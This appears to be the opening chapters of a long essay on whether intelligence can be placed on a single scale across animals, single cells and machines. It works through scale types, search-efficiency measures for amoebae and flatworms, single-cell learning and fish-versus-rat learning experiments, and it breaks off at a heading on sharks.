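# Measuring intelligence across species and beyond the human level

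## What a single scale of intelligence would require

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to solve problems and learn from experience. Psychologists have measured it in people for more than a century, mostly with IQ tests. Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour across species, have tested rats, pigeons, monkeys and fish for about as long, and computer scientists now test programs as well. These traditions developed largely separately, with different tasks and different ideas of what a score means. Yet people call a dog smarter than a goldfish and a child smarter than a dog, and they ask when a machine will be smarter than anyone. Such comparisons presuppose a single scale with a place on it for every thinking thing.

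### The line from mouse to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, drew a well-known version of that scale for his lectures and described it in the essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that in ordinary life the scale seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein because people deal only with other people. His own line puts the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the two human points almost touching, and extends far to the right, past any living thing. In his view, two humans differ far less in design than either does from a chimpanzee, because all human brains have the same main parts.

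The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same picture in a TED talk excerpted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. He described AI starting at "zero intelligence", taking many years to reach the level of a mouse and many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and then passing from the village idiot to beyond the physicist Ed Witten in moments. Superintelligence is further along the scale and refers to a system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks.

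This picture requires more than a ranking. Bostrom's warning about speed depends on the human stretch of the line being short, so the distances must be meaningful and his starting point must be a real zero. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disputed the distances as early as 2006, when he told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far to the right, but neither had a way to measure them. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on the blog Slate Star Codex, listed what the spacing might rest on: the evolutionary work behind a brain, its number of neurons, its structure, or its performance on tasks. These are different quantities and need not give the same gaps. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, examined whether humans really fill a narrow band, but used no formal unit of distance.

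### The ladder of nature

Russ Dewey's textbook chapter *Early Comparative Psychology* traces the habit of ranking living things to Aristotle's Scala Naturae, or ladder of nature. According to *Before Linnaeus and Darwin*, the Chinese naturalist Li Shizhen also ranked animals "from humble to noble", starting with insects and moving through fish, reptiles, birds and beasts to humans.

Darwin replaced the ladder with a branching tree, but he applied this idea less firmly to minds than to bodies. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, quote his remark that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". They read it as viewing animal minds in terms of their similarity to ours. George Romanes, Darwin's younger associate, went further and drew up a chart that ranked animals by mental level and matched the levels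 to the ages at which a human infant reaches the same abilities. Comparative psychologists used a "phylogenetic scale" of this kind until about the 1930s, according to Dewey, and traces of it lasted much longer.

William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized those traces in 1969. One of their targets was M. E. Bitterman, who had compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys, sorted their performance into "fishlike" and "ratlike", and written of what appears "as we ascend the phyletic scale". Hodos and Campbell objected that living species are the tips of a branching tree, not steps on a scale, an argument that Macphail (1987) sets out and accepts in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. Rats did not descend from goldfish, and both lineages have kept evolving since they split. A series running from fish to rat therefore cannot retrace the evolution of intelligence, because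 its members are "not representative of a common evolutionary lineage". Dewey concludes that a rat that became a little smarter would not start to think like a cat.

The objection shows that we cannot rank minds by order of descent, but it does not rule out comparing them. Giraffes did not descend from ostriches, or ostriches from giraffes, but we can still measure which is taller. Macphail argues similarly that if one species could solve a wider range of problems than another, it would be reasonable to call it more intelligent, even if the two had evolved along quite different paths. *In what sense are dogs special?* notes a recent revival of interest in placing species on a single ordering, though it instead explains a species' abilities by its ancestry and way of life. A single scale, if there is one, has to come from measurement rather than descent, and that requires some agreement on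 what to measure.

### Rival definitions

In 2007, AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed the definition as a formula. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) discusses it alongside François Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Some animal behaviour researchers instead value flexibility in finding novel solutions, according to Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind*. For example, a green heron may throw an object into the water to lure fish.

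The tradition of human testing defines intelligence as what its tests measure. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes as a hierarchy with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as memory and fluid reasoning in the middle, and the general factor, or *g*, at the top. The general factor summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Such tests work poorly on non-humans. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a small program from 2003 that could score relatively well on many IQ tests, though nobody would call it intelligent. In people, skill at the puzzles goes along with other abilities, but the program had no other abilities.

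The choice of definition can reverse a ranking even within one species. Evans, Smith and Raine (2017), in *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees*, gave 85 worker bumblebees a visual learning task in the laboratory and then followed the same bees for the rest of their foraging lives. Fast and slow learners brought in food at comparable rates, but the fast learners tended to collect less over a lifetime. In a pair of bees that fits this trend, the fast learner ranks higher if intelligence is defined as efficient learning, but lower if it is defined as success at reaching a goal. The amount a bee collects over its lifetime also depends on much besides cognition, including its body and luck, and the definition based on goals counts all of these. Subtracting their effects would mean changing the definition.

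### Order, distance and zero

Even if the definition of intelligence were settled, the meaning of the scores would depend on the type of scale. Race placings form an ordinal scale, which gives only the order of the runners, so the winner may have finished a fraction of a second or a minute ahead of the runner-up. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, on which differences also have meaning, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. Ratios are not meaningful on this scale because its zero is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat. The kelvin scale starts at a true zero and is therefore a ratio scale. Since 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293 kelvins, a 20-degree day is about 3.5 per cent hotter than a 10-degree day, not twice as hot.

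With an ordinal scale of intelligence, a scientist could say that a human ranks above a rat. With an interval scale, they could also compare differences, saying for example that the step from rat to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human. Only a ratio scale would make it meaningful to say that a human is ten times as intelligent as a rat, and it would require a definition of zero intelligence.

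Yudkowsky's drawing needs at least an interval scale because it compares distances between levels of intelligence. If the mouse scores 1, the chimpanzee 8, an ordinary person 9 and Einstein 9.1, the step from the ordinary person to Einstein is one seventieth of the step from mouse to chimpanzee. But on an ordinal scale, any relabelling that keeps the order is equally good. Raising ten to the power of each score keeps the order, yet it makes the step to Einstein more than twice the step from mouse to chimpanzee. Unless there are independent grounds for preferring one set of numbers, the claim that Einstein is close to everyone else is neither true nor false.

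Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare present-day tests to early thermometers, which people built before they knew exactly what temperature was. Test makers judge how hard an item is by how well some population does on it. This works tolerably within one species but poorly between species, since a task that most rats fail may be easy for a crow. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo would rather derive difficulty from the theory of computation, particularly Kolmogorov complexity.

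The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of "01" repeated half a million times has low complexity, because a single short line of code prints it. A million coin tosses recorded as binary digits have no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints them is almost certainly about as long as the string itself. There are far fewer short programs than strings, and fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language shifts the complexity by at most a fixed amount that does not depend on the string.

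No program can compute this quantity for every string, so test makers use workable variants. For example, Hernández-Orallo's C-test includes series-completion problems with complexities of 9, 12 and 14, measured by a variant that also counts running time. Difficulty measured this way does not depend on who attempts the task. But it does not determine which tasks belong in the test, and different species, such as bees and bats, will not find the same tasks worth solving.

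### Profiles and partial orders

One way around that problem is to score several abilities separately, giving each animal or machine a profile of scores for abilities such as spatial memory, speed of learning and tool use. If A scores at least as high as B on every ability and higher on at least one, A ranks above B regardless of which abilities are considered most important. If each scores higher than the other on at least one ability, the profiles alone give no ranking. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order.

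According to research that Leadbeater and Thornton summarise, *Heliconius* butterflies, which remember routes between distant flowers, have better long-term visual memory than their relatives but do no better on tasks with smells. On those two abilities, they rank above their relatives. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, remembers the thousands of places where it stores seeds, which few people could do. People outdo the nutcracker at almost everything else, but the partial order ranks neither above the other because each is better at something.

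Clear rankings also become rarer as the list of abilities grows. If abilities varied independently, the chance that one of two randomly chosen profiles would be ahead on every ability would be 1 in 2 with two abilities and 1 in 512 with ten. Correlation between abilities makes clear rankings more common, so it matters whether anything like *g* exists outside our own species.

Ranking animals on a single scale requires weighting their scores for different abilities, and the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose one animal scores 8 for memory and 3 for tool use, and another scores 5 for each. With equal weights, the first ranks higher, by 11 to 10, but if tool use counts double, the second does, by 15 to 14. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no choice of weights is neutral, because there are too many possible goals and environments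 and no privileged way to sort them. They write that one model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result.

### The case against any single line

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made the popular case against a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He regards the line from mouse to superintelligence as a return of the old ladder of nature. If intelligence had one dimension, he argues, it should be possible to rank animals such as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale by intelligence, and nobody has the evidence to do it. He instead imagines a space of possible minds, each with its own mix of strong and weak abilities. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless and that future machines will differ from people but not rank above them.

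Oldenburg and colleagues call views of this kind pluralism. They note that if every strategy that keeps a species alive counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He was willing to suppose that intelligence has many dimensions but denied that Kelly's conclusion follows. Playing center field in baseball also takes many skills, among them running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league center fielder is better than Felten at all of them. This is a comparison by partial order, and it is sound where one side leads on every ability. A reader commenting on the post pointed out a weakness in the analogy. People know fairly well what skills a center fielder needs, but the reader doubted that anyone knows the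 components of intelligence as well. The standard is also very strict. Humans do not outrank a nutcracker by this test, because the bird is better than they are on at least one ability.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask for less. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, they say that it is not, but that humans still far outclass chimpanzees. This claim would fit a looser rule than Felten's, under which one system ranks above another if nearly every reasonable weighting of abilities puts it higher. The objection that the weights are arbitrary is then strong only when the two systems are closely matched. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

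Yudkowsky and Soares cite the moon landings as evidence that humans are more intelligent than other animals. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that such feats reflect power, the ability to change one's environment, and that humans owe their power to technology. Modern people differ little biologically from ancestors who lacked that technology. Some of the difference between what a chimpanzee and an astronaut can do therefore comes from tools and knowledge inherited from earlier generations. Finding out how much would require tests that set individuals of both species the same tasks without that inheritance.

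## Bacteria and other single cells: intelligence as efficient search

A bacterium has no tools, teachers or culture, so whatever it achieves comes from its own body and genes. It also has no neurons, yet *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, finds its way towards food, and biologists understand the process well enough to quantify its performance.

### How E. coli climbs a gradient

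Chemotaxis is the movement of a cell up or down a chemical gradient. *E. coli* does this without steering. It compares the present concentration with that of a few moments earlier. The cell is too small to compare the concentrations at its front and back, because random collisions with water molecules turn it around before it could get a reliable reading, as Endres explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026).

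*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (Krembel, Colin and Sourjik, 2015) describes how the bacterium *E. coli* moves toward attractants. The cell swims straight for about a second (a "run"), then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random new direction. An enzyme, CheA, attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then triggers tumbling. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to receptors on the cell's surface, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the run lasts longer.

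On its own, this mechanism would make the cell swim straight wherever food was plentiful, whether or not the concentration was still rising. A slower process prevents this. One enzyme adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and another removes them. More tags make CheA more active again, cancelling the attractant's effect. The number of tags follows the concentration with a delay of a few seconds, so it serves as a record of recent conditions. If the concentration stays constant, the tags catch up and normal tumbling resumes, but if it keeps rising, they lag behind and the run continues. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer on average than runs down it, and the cell drifts towards the food.

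Krembel and colleagues tested how much this memory matters by building 16 versions of one receptor, each with a different combination of its four tagging sites disabled. Cells with the intact receptor responded to concentrations spanning nearly four orders of magnitude. Each lost site narrowed the range about tenfold on average, and cells with only one working site failed to follow a gradient across soft agar.

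### How much a bacterium senses

In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured, in bits, how much the cell learns about its surroundings. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. They tracked swimming cells and used fluorescent proteins in other cells, which were held still, to record how CheA activity responded to small changes in concentration. In shallow gradients, the cells obtained only about 0.01 bits per second. To determine before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling, they would need about one bit per second, a hundred times as much.

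A cell can still make progress on so little because a weak bias adds up over many runs. Mattingly and colleagues derived a ceiling on its drift speed *v* up the gradient, relative to its swimming speed *v*₀:

*v* / *v*₀ ≤ *F* √(ln 2 · *I* / 12*D*)

Here *I* is the information rate in bits per second, *D* is the rate at which random collisions turn the cell, and *F* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the cell's pattern of runs and tumbles (about 0.53 for a typical cell). At 0.01 bits per second, the ceiling is about 6 per cent of the swimming speed. Real cells used their information well, reaching about 66 per cent of the ceiling it set.

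Bacteria are much worse at collecting information than at using it. Physics limits how well they can sense, because attractant molecules reach the cell at random moments, so even a perfect sensor would be somewhat uncertain about the concentration. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria come close to this limit. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) calculated the most information relevant to chemotaxis that a cell could collect, and compared it with measurements from single cells. In the shallowest gradients the cells captured about 1 per cent of the available information. The figure rose to about 10 per cent in the steepest gradient considered, but mainly because the limit itself levels off there. Most of the loss came from noise in the cell's own signalling.

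This loss slows the bacterium less than proportionally, because the speed ceiling grows with the square root of the information rate. A hundredfold gain in information would raise the ceiling at most tenfold. In simulations that Endres describes, an ideal cell climbed only a few times faster than a real one. A better sensor might use more energy than its benefit justifies, or interfere with other tasks, such as sensing many substances over a wide range of concentrations. *E. coli* has no single efficiency, since it is 66 per cent efficient against one standard and 1 per cent efficient against another, and both figures are well defined.

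### An IQ from the genome

Another approach is to count the parts a bacterium has for sensing. Galperin (2005), in *A census of membrane-bound and intracellular signal transduction proteins in bacteria*, searched 167 genomes of bacteria and archaea, a separate group of single-celled organisms, for seven classes of signalling protein. Galperin then gave each organism a "bacterial IQ":

IQ = 50,000 × √(*n* − 5) / *L*

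In this formula, *n* is the number of signalling proteins and *L* is the length of the genome in thousands of DNA letters. The number of signalling proteins grows roughly as the square of genome size, so without the square root, large genomes would score high automatically. Galperin chose the two constants so that 9 proteins in a genome of one million letters, or 105 in a genome of five million, give an IQ of 100. The score is undefined for an organism with fewer than six signalling proteins.

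*E. coli*, the best-studied bacterium, scores rather poorly. It has only five of the receptors that guide chemotaxis. *Bdellovibrio bacteriovorus*, a bacterium that invades *E. coli* and grows inside it, has four times as many, and almost twice as many of the main sensor enzymes, in a smaller genome. *Wolinella succinogenes*, which lives in the rumen of cattle, scored highest.

Galperin presented the score as a measure of an organism's potential to adapt to varied conditions. Unlike the profile that the dolphin researcher Denise Herzing gave microbes as a group, it distinguishes one bacterium from another. But it measures the number of signalling proteins relative to genome size, not behaviour. Galperin pointed out that *Myxococcus xanthus* has extremely complex behaviour, but its genome is so large that it would need more than 550 signalling proteins to join the top scorers. The census also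 left out simpler regulators that combine sensor and switch in one protein. These make up the majority of bacterial signalling systems, so including them could change the ranking.

### Can a single cell learn?

Psychologists care more about whether behaviour changes with experience. Chemotaxis needs a memory of only a few seconds, but bacteria can also retain information from further back. In *PRX Life* in May 2026, a team from Georgia Tech and Carnegie Mellon compared *E. coli* from stable conditions with *E. coli* that had experienced alternating periods of plentiful and scarce food. According to The News International's *Bacteria can remember without brain, new study finds* (2026), the second group adapted to new food far faster, even though both groups were now in the same conditions. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* adds that the memory lasts across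 generations.

The result shows that unstable conditions leave bacteria better prepared for change, but not that the bacteria predict when it will come. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell, comes closer to prediction. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes a 2008 experiment in which the slime mould learned to anticipate regularly timed puffs of cold air.

The best-established kind of learning in single cells is habituation, in which the response to a repeated, harmless stimulus fades. *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism visible to the naked eye, contracts when jolted but stops contracting after repeated jolts. UC San Francisco (2026) reports that this learning relies on molecular machinery like that of neurons in the human brain. However, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that *Stentor*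 habituated faster when researchers blocked its production of new proteins, the opposite of what such drugs do in animals.

Associative learning, in which an organism connects two events as Pavlov's dogs connected a bell with food, is much more contentious. *Where Association Ends* (Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the experiments on invertebrates, plants and single cells, and found "no adequate evidence" of associative learning in paramecia or *Physarum*, despite more than a century of attempts. Chis-Ciure and Levin, who argue for intelligence without neurons, agree in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025) that the experiments are fraught with difficulties. They summarise the review as finding that reports of such learning are at least partly hard to replicate.

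Simpler explanations for apparent learning can be difficult to rule out. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* describes an experiment in which *Paramecium* cells that had received electric shocks together with a vibration came to avoid the vibration alone. The experiment did not rule out that the shocks had made the cells more responsive to any disturbance. A control group that receives the same shocks and vibrations at unrelated times can distinguish this effect from associative learning.

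Other researchers think the field gave up too early. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, re-examined Beatrice Gelber's neglected work on conditioning in paramecia and argued that the old criticisms of it are no longer decisive. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) reported positive results in amoebae in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*. The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn* describes a 2021 experiment on three species of amoeba that normally move towards the cathode of an electric field. The researchers placed attractive peptides at the anode, and the amoebae began to move there and continued to do so when the peptides were gone. Ken Cheng, a biologist who did not take part, considered this probably the best evidence so far because the cells acted against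 their natural tendency. In 2026, Gershman and others reported associative learning in *Stentor* after pairing weak taps with strong ones, according to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*.

These later results weaken the review's conclusion about protists such as amoebae and *Stentor*, but they come from few laboratories and don't cover *E. coli*. Even if they are confirmed, a conditioning test would give little more than a pass or a fail for most single cells. A scale that includes bacteria needs a task that bacteria perform all the time.

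### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose search. They take up an idea that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed for human problem-solving, in which a thinker moves step by step from a starting position to a goal. Intelligence, on this view, is what keeps the thinker from having to try every possibility. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a problem by five components, which together make up its "problem space":

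- **States** are the configurations the system can be in, including the starting states and the goal states.
- **Operators** are the moves that lead from one state to another. Each has a cost, for instance in energy.
- **Constraints** exclude moves that are physically impossible.
- **Evaluation** assigns each state a value according to the system's goals.
- **The horizon** is the number of steps ahead that the system takes into account.

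The next step is to imagine a blind searcher that faces the same problem, with the same constraints and costs, but chooses its moves at random. Search efficiency, *K*, compares the two:

*K* = log₁₀ (average cost of blind search / average cost of the agent's search)

If a reader wandering at random through a library takes 1,000 minutes on average to find a book, and a reader using the catalogue takes 10, the second reader is 100 times as efficient, so *K* is 2. A *K* of zero means the search is as efficient as chance, and each further unit means a tenfold increase in efficiency. The formula applies to anything that pursues a goal using a measurable amount of time or other resources, whether or not it has neurons.

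The first worked example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba about five times as long as *E. coli* that crawls by pushing out bulges called pseudopods. Like *E. coli*, it follows chemical gradients, here of a signalling molecule called cyclic AMP. Chis-Ciure and Levin treat about 500 patches of its membrane as the states and the growth of pseudopods as the operators. Membrane tension sets the constraints, and energy use per unit of distance is the evaluation. They estimate a horizon of one 0.3-second step, about the time cyclic AMP takes to diffuse across the cell.

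To calculate *K*, they consider a journey of ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres. An amoeba that wanders at random spreads out at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives a blind search time of 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, or roughly four to five and a half hours. They estimate that a real amoeba in a gradient takes about 100 seconds. The real amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times as efficient as the blind searcher, which gives a *K* between 2.18 and 2.30.

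The second example is head regeneration in the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*. When Emmons-Bell and colleagues kept the worms in water with barium chloride, which disrupts the flow of ions through their cells, about 83 per cent lost their heads within three days. By day 37, they had grown new heads that tolerated the chemical. About 2,700 of the worm's gene transcripts, just under 2 per cent, differed in activity between the new heads and normal ones.

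Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance required the right combination of ten changes among those 2,700, which allows about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. They also assume that 100,000 stem cells search in parallel, each trying one combination every 30 hours. Trying every combination would then take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 190 billion billion years. The worm took 37 days, or about 3.2 million seconds. It was roughly 10²¹ times faster, so *K* is about 21.

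### What the numbers depend on

The gap between a flatworm's *K* of 21 and an amoeba's *K* of 2.3 depends heavily on how the two problems are set up, as a few changes to the assumptions show, so it is not simply a difference in intelligence.

| Problem | Assumption | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Amoeba | As published, goal 0.1 mm away | 2.2–2.3 |
| Amoeba | Alternative formula for a random walk | 1.9–2.0 |
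| Amoeba | Same speed, goal 1 mm away | 3.2–3.3 |
| Flatworm | As published, ten genes must change | 21 |
| Flatworm | Five genes must change | 9 |
| Flatworm | Twenty genes must change | 44 |

Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss the alternative formula and correctly note that it makes little difference. The distance to the goal matters more. A random walker needs time proportional to the square of the distance, while a cell moving steadily towards its goal needs time proportional only to the distance. Every tenfold increase in distance therefore adds 1 to *K*, even though the cell is no more intelligent. In this example, *K* is not normalised for the difficulty of the task, although Chis-Ciure and Levin say that this normalisation is automatic.

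The same is true of a real bacterium. In the steepest gradient that Mattingly and colleagues tested in 2021, *E. coli* drifted towards the attractant at about 1.7 micrometres per second, so it would travel a millimetre in about ten minutes. Their data on cells swimming without a gradient imply that a random search over that distance would take about an hour and a half, which makes *K* about 1. If the gradient extended over a centimetre, the drift would take about an hour and a half and the random search more than six days, so *K* would be about 2.

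The amoeba's time of 100 seconds is also questionable. It implies a speed of 60 micrometres per minute, yet the pseudopods in the same model are about 3 micrometres long and appear roughly every 15 seconds. If each pseudopod carried the cell forward by its full length, the amoeba would move 12 micrometres per minute and need more than eight minutes for the journey. *K* would then be about 1.5, which is still well above chance, but the saving would be 30- to 40-fold instead of 150- to 200-fold.

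The flatworm figure is far less robust, because nobody knows how many genes had to change. Chis-Ciure and Levin call ten a very conservative choice and regard the resulting *K* of 21 as a minimum. However, many of the 2,700 differences may be side effects, and assuming five necessary changes instead of ten lowers *K* by 12. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations would have worked, a blind search would succeed about a million times sooner, and *K* would fall to about 15.

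It is also unclear whether the worm searched at all. Flatworms rarely if ever meet barium in such amounts in nature, but they may have inherited a general response to disturbed ion levels that barium triggers. In that case, the search took place through natural selection over many generations, and the 37 days are only the time the response takes. After 30 days in fresh water, the worm has also lost its tolerance, and a second exposure to barium destroys its head again within a day.

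A folding protein can have a very high *K*. Suppose a protein chain has 100 links, each with three possible positions. It then has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and trying one every ten-trillionth of a second would take about 5 × 10³⁴ seconds. Many real proteins fold in a second or less, which would give a *K* of almost 35, well above the flatworm's. This contrast is known as Levinthal's paradox, and it is resolved by the forces between the links, which guide the chain towards its final shape. The chain keeps its high *K* if those forces count as part of its strategy, but loses most of its advantage if they count as constraints that the blind searcher must also obey. The definition of *K* does not specify where constraints end and strategy begins, and the line is no easier to draw for a cell, which is made of molecules obeying such forces. Chis-Ciure and Levin might accept a high score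 for a protein, since they think cognition may begin below the level of the cell, in networks of molecules or even in materials.

*K* works better when two agents face exactly the same problem, such as two strains of *E. coli* covering the same distance in the same gradient. If their *K* values differ by 1, one strain reaches the goal with a tenth of the resources the other uses. But a blind search would use the same resources in both cases, so the baseline cancels out, and dividing one strain's resource use by the other's gives the same information. The random baseline is needed only for comparisons between different problems, where the choice of baseline can change the answer by many units.

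### The dispute over cognition without neurons

Some philosophers object to measuring intelligence in single cells at all, whatever the results. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply to two of them. Fred Adams argued in 2018 that researchers stretch the meaning of "learning", "memory" and "decisions" when they apply those words to cells and plants. On Adams's account, cognition requires representations, which are internal states that are about something. These states must present their object in a particular way, as one can think of Venus as the morning star or as the evening star, and they must be capable of being wrong.

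Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with another flatworm experiment. A pattern of voltages across the worm's tissue influences how many heads grow after an injury. Researchers altered this pattern in worms with one head. The worms looked normal until someone cut them. The pieces then grew two heads, and did so again after later cuts. The altered pattern corresponds to a body that does not yet exist, and Chis-Ciure and Levin regard it as a stored representation of a goal. They add that regeneration can go wrong in ways that resemble errors of perception or memory.

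The experiment is a good reason to take representation outside the nervous system seriously, but it concerns an animal with many thousands of cells. The closest equivalent in *E. coli* is the number of methyl groups on its receptors, which tracks the concentration a few seconds earlier. The two sides disagree about whether that number represents the concentration or is merely one of its effects. The answer hardly matters to Cheng, who defines cognition as acquiring, integrating and using information about the world. "All life is cognitive," he told The Transmitter, since no cell could climb a chemical gradient without using information about concentrations. Chis-Ciure and Levin are more cautious and concede that a high *K* does not by itself amount to cognition in Adams's sense.

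Carrie Figdor objected in 2022 that cognitive functions evolve together with the structures that carry them out, so biologists cannot identify a function apart from its lineage and physical basis. If an amoeba and a monkey both "decide" where to go, the word may refer to two different traits. Figdor therefore doubts that comparing their decisions is like comparing the heights of a giraffe and an ostrich, which looks harmless because height is plainly the same property in both animals.

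Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that calling a system cognitive is a claim about which scientific tools work on it, and that experiments can test the claim by whether it leads to new discoveries. They also point out that their account still includes the biology, because its constraints, costs and horizons come from measurements on particular organisms, such as membrane tension in the amoeba and the timing of cell division in the flatworm. Most of these measurements, however, are not used to calculate *K*, so the detailed descriptions of each organism are a better answer to Figdor than the *K* values are. The states in the amoeba's problem space are patches of membrane, but its *K* is calculated from a journey across 100 micrometres. For the flatworm, the states are cell densities and voltages, while *K* is calculated from combinations of genes.

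## Sharks: are all non-human vertebrates equally intelligent?

Sharks are a good test of the claim that all non-human vertebrates are equally intelligent. They are only distantly related to mammals and birds, since sharks and rays have existed as a group for more than 400 million years, but they can take many of the tests that psychologists give to rats and pigeons. For example, a shark can learn which of two pictures leads to food, and researchers can measure how many sessions it needs, how long it remembers the answer and how well it copes when the rule changes.

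In a book and several papers between 1982 and 1987, Macphail proposed the "null hypothesis" that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. Two species differ in kind if one has a mental mechanism that the other lacks, and in degree if both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently. Macphail thought that intelligent behaviour depends mainly on forming associations, and that humans differ from other animals because only humans have a faculty for language. If the hypothesis is right, the mouse and the chimpanzee belong at the same point on Yudkowsky's line.

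### Why a failed test proves little

If a rat solves a problem and a fish does not, the fish may be less intelligent, but it may also see the signals poorly, find the lever awkward, be less hungry or care less about the reward. These last four differences are contextual variables, which are factors other than cognitive ability that change a test score. *Smart sharks* (Brown and Schluessel, 2022) describes an experiment in which five of eight young Port Jackson sharks learned to swim to a feeding place when they heard jazz. The sharks did not learn to tell jazz from blues, which could reflect limited intelligence or could mean that the two sound alike to a shark.

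Macphail wanted researchers to rule out such explanations before claiming a difference in intelligence. Under this rule, one clear success shows that a species has an ability, but a failure shows only that the ability did not appear under the test conditions.

### Goldfish and rats

Some of the best candidates for a real difference in intelligence came from comparing fish with mammals. Bitterman (1975) brought these comparisons together in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, six years after Hodos and Campbell criticized him for sorting animals into "fishlike" and "ratlike".

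In one set of experiments on probability learning, an animal chooses repeatedly between red and green. Red leads to food on a random 70 per cent of trials, and green on the other 30 per cent. An animal that always picks red is right 70 per cent of the time, and rats and rhesus monkeys tend towards this strategy. Goldfish often pick red on a random 70 per cent of trials instead, which makes their first choice right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Pigeons and painted turtles do the same. Bitterman knew of no normal mammal that matched the odds at random, although rats that had lost much of their cortex early in life did.

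In reversal learning, an animal first learns, for example, that red brings food and green does not. The experimenter then repeatedly switches which colour brings food. Rats, pigeons and painted turtles usually make fewer errors as the reversals continue, but goldfish usually do not improve. In one experiment with 24 reversals, however, goldfish did improve when they had to touch a white target before the two colours appeared and a light of the correct colour shone while they ate.

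A change of procedure turned failure into success, as Macphail would have predicted. But Bitterman suspected that fish improve by a different process, since rats and pigeons need no such help. Pigeons improve partly because they forget, so they begin later reversals less attached to the colour that used to be correct. In memory tests after each reversal, the pigeons remembered less and less, while the goldfish, whose memory was worse to begin with, showed no such decline.

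Nobody knows how to make a rat and a goldfish equally hungry, or how many worms motivate a fish as much as a food pellet motivates a rat. Bitterman therefore proposed varying the conditions systematically instead of trying to make them equal. For example, rats that find food on only half of their training trials usually persist longer once the food stops than rats that found it every time. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, showed the opposite pattern. They did so whether they were moderately hungry or much hungrier, so hunger is unlikely to explain the difference between fish and rats.

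The same method can check the size of the reward, the effort required or the visibility of the signals. But the variables may interact, so a full test of five variables at three levels each would need 243 groups of animals.

Even a difference that survives such checks may have little to do with intelligence. Rats switched from a good reward to a poorer one work less well than rats that never had the good one. Goldfish whose reward dropped from 40 worms to four kept responding as fast as before. This could mean that rats anticipate a particular reward and goldfish do not, or it could mean that goldfish do not get upset when the reward shrinks. The second explanation fits the finding that rats on a sedative behaved like the goldfish, even though they could still tell large rewards from small ones.

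Bitterman did not conclude that rats are more intelligent than goldfish. Scores depend on the senses as well as on learning ability, so a species with poor eyesight could be the better learner and still have a lower best score. He saw more promise in mathematical models of learning. He and a colleague fitted one model to the reversal learning of both pigeons and goldfish, changing only five parameters, such as the rates of learning and forgetting. In that model, the two species differ only in degree. But the model has five parameters, and a species could be ahead on one and behind on another.

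### What sharks and rays have learned

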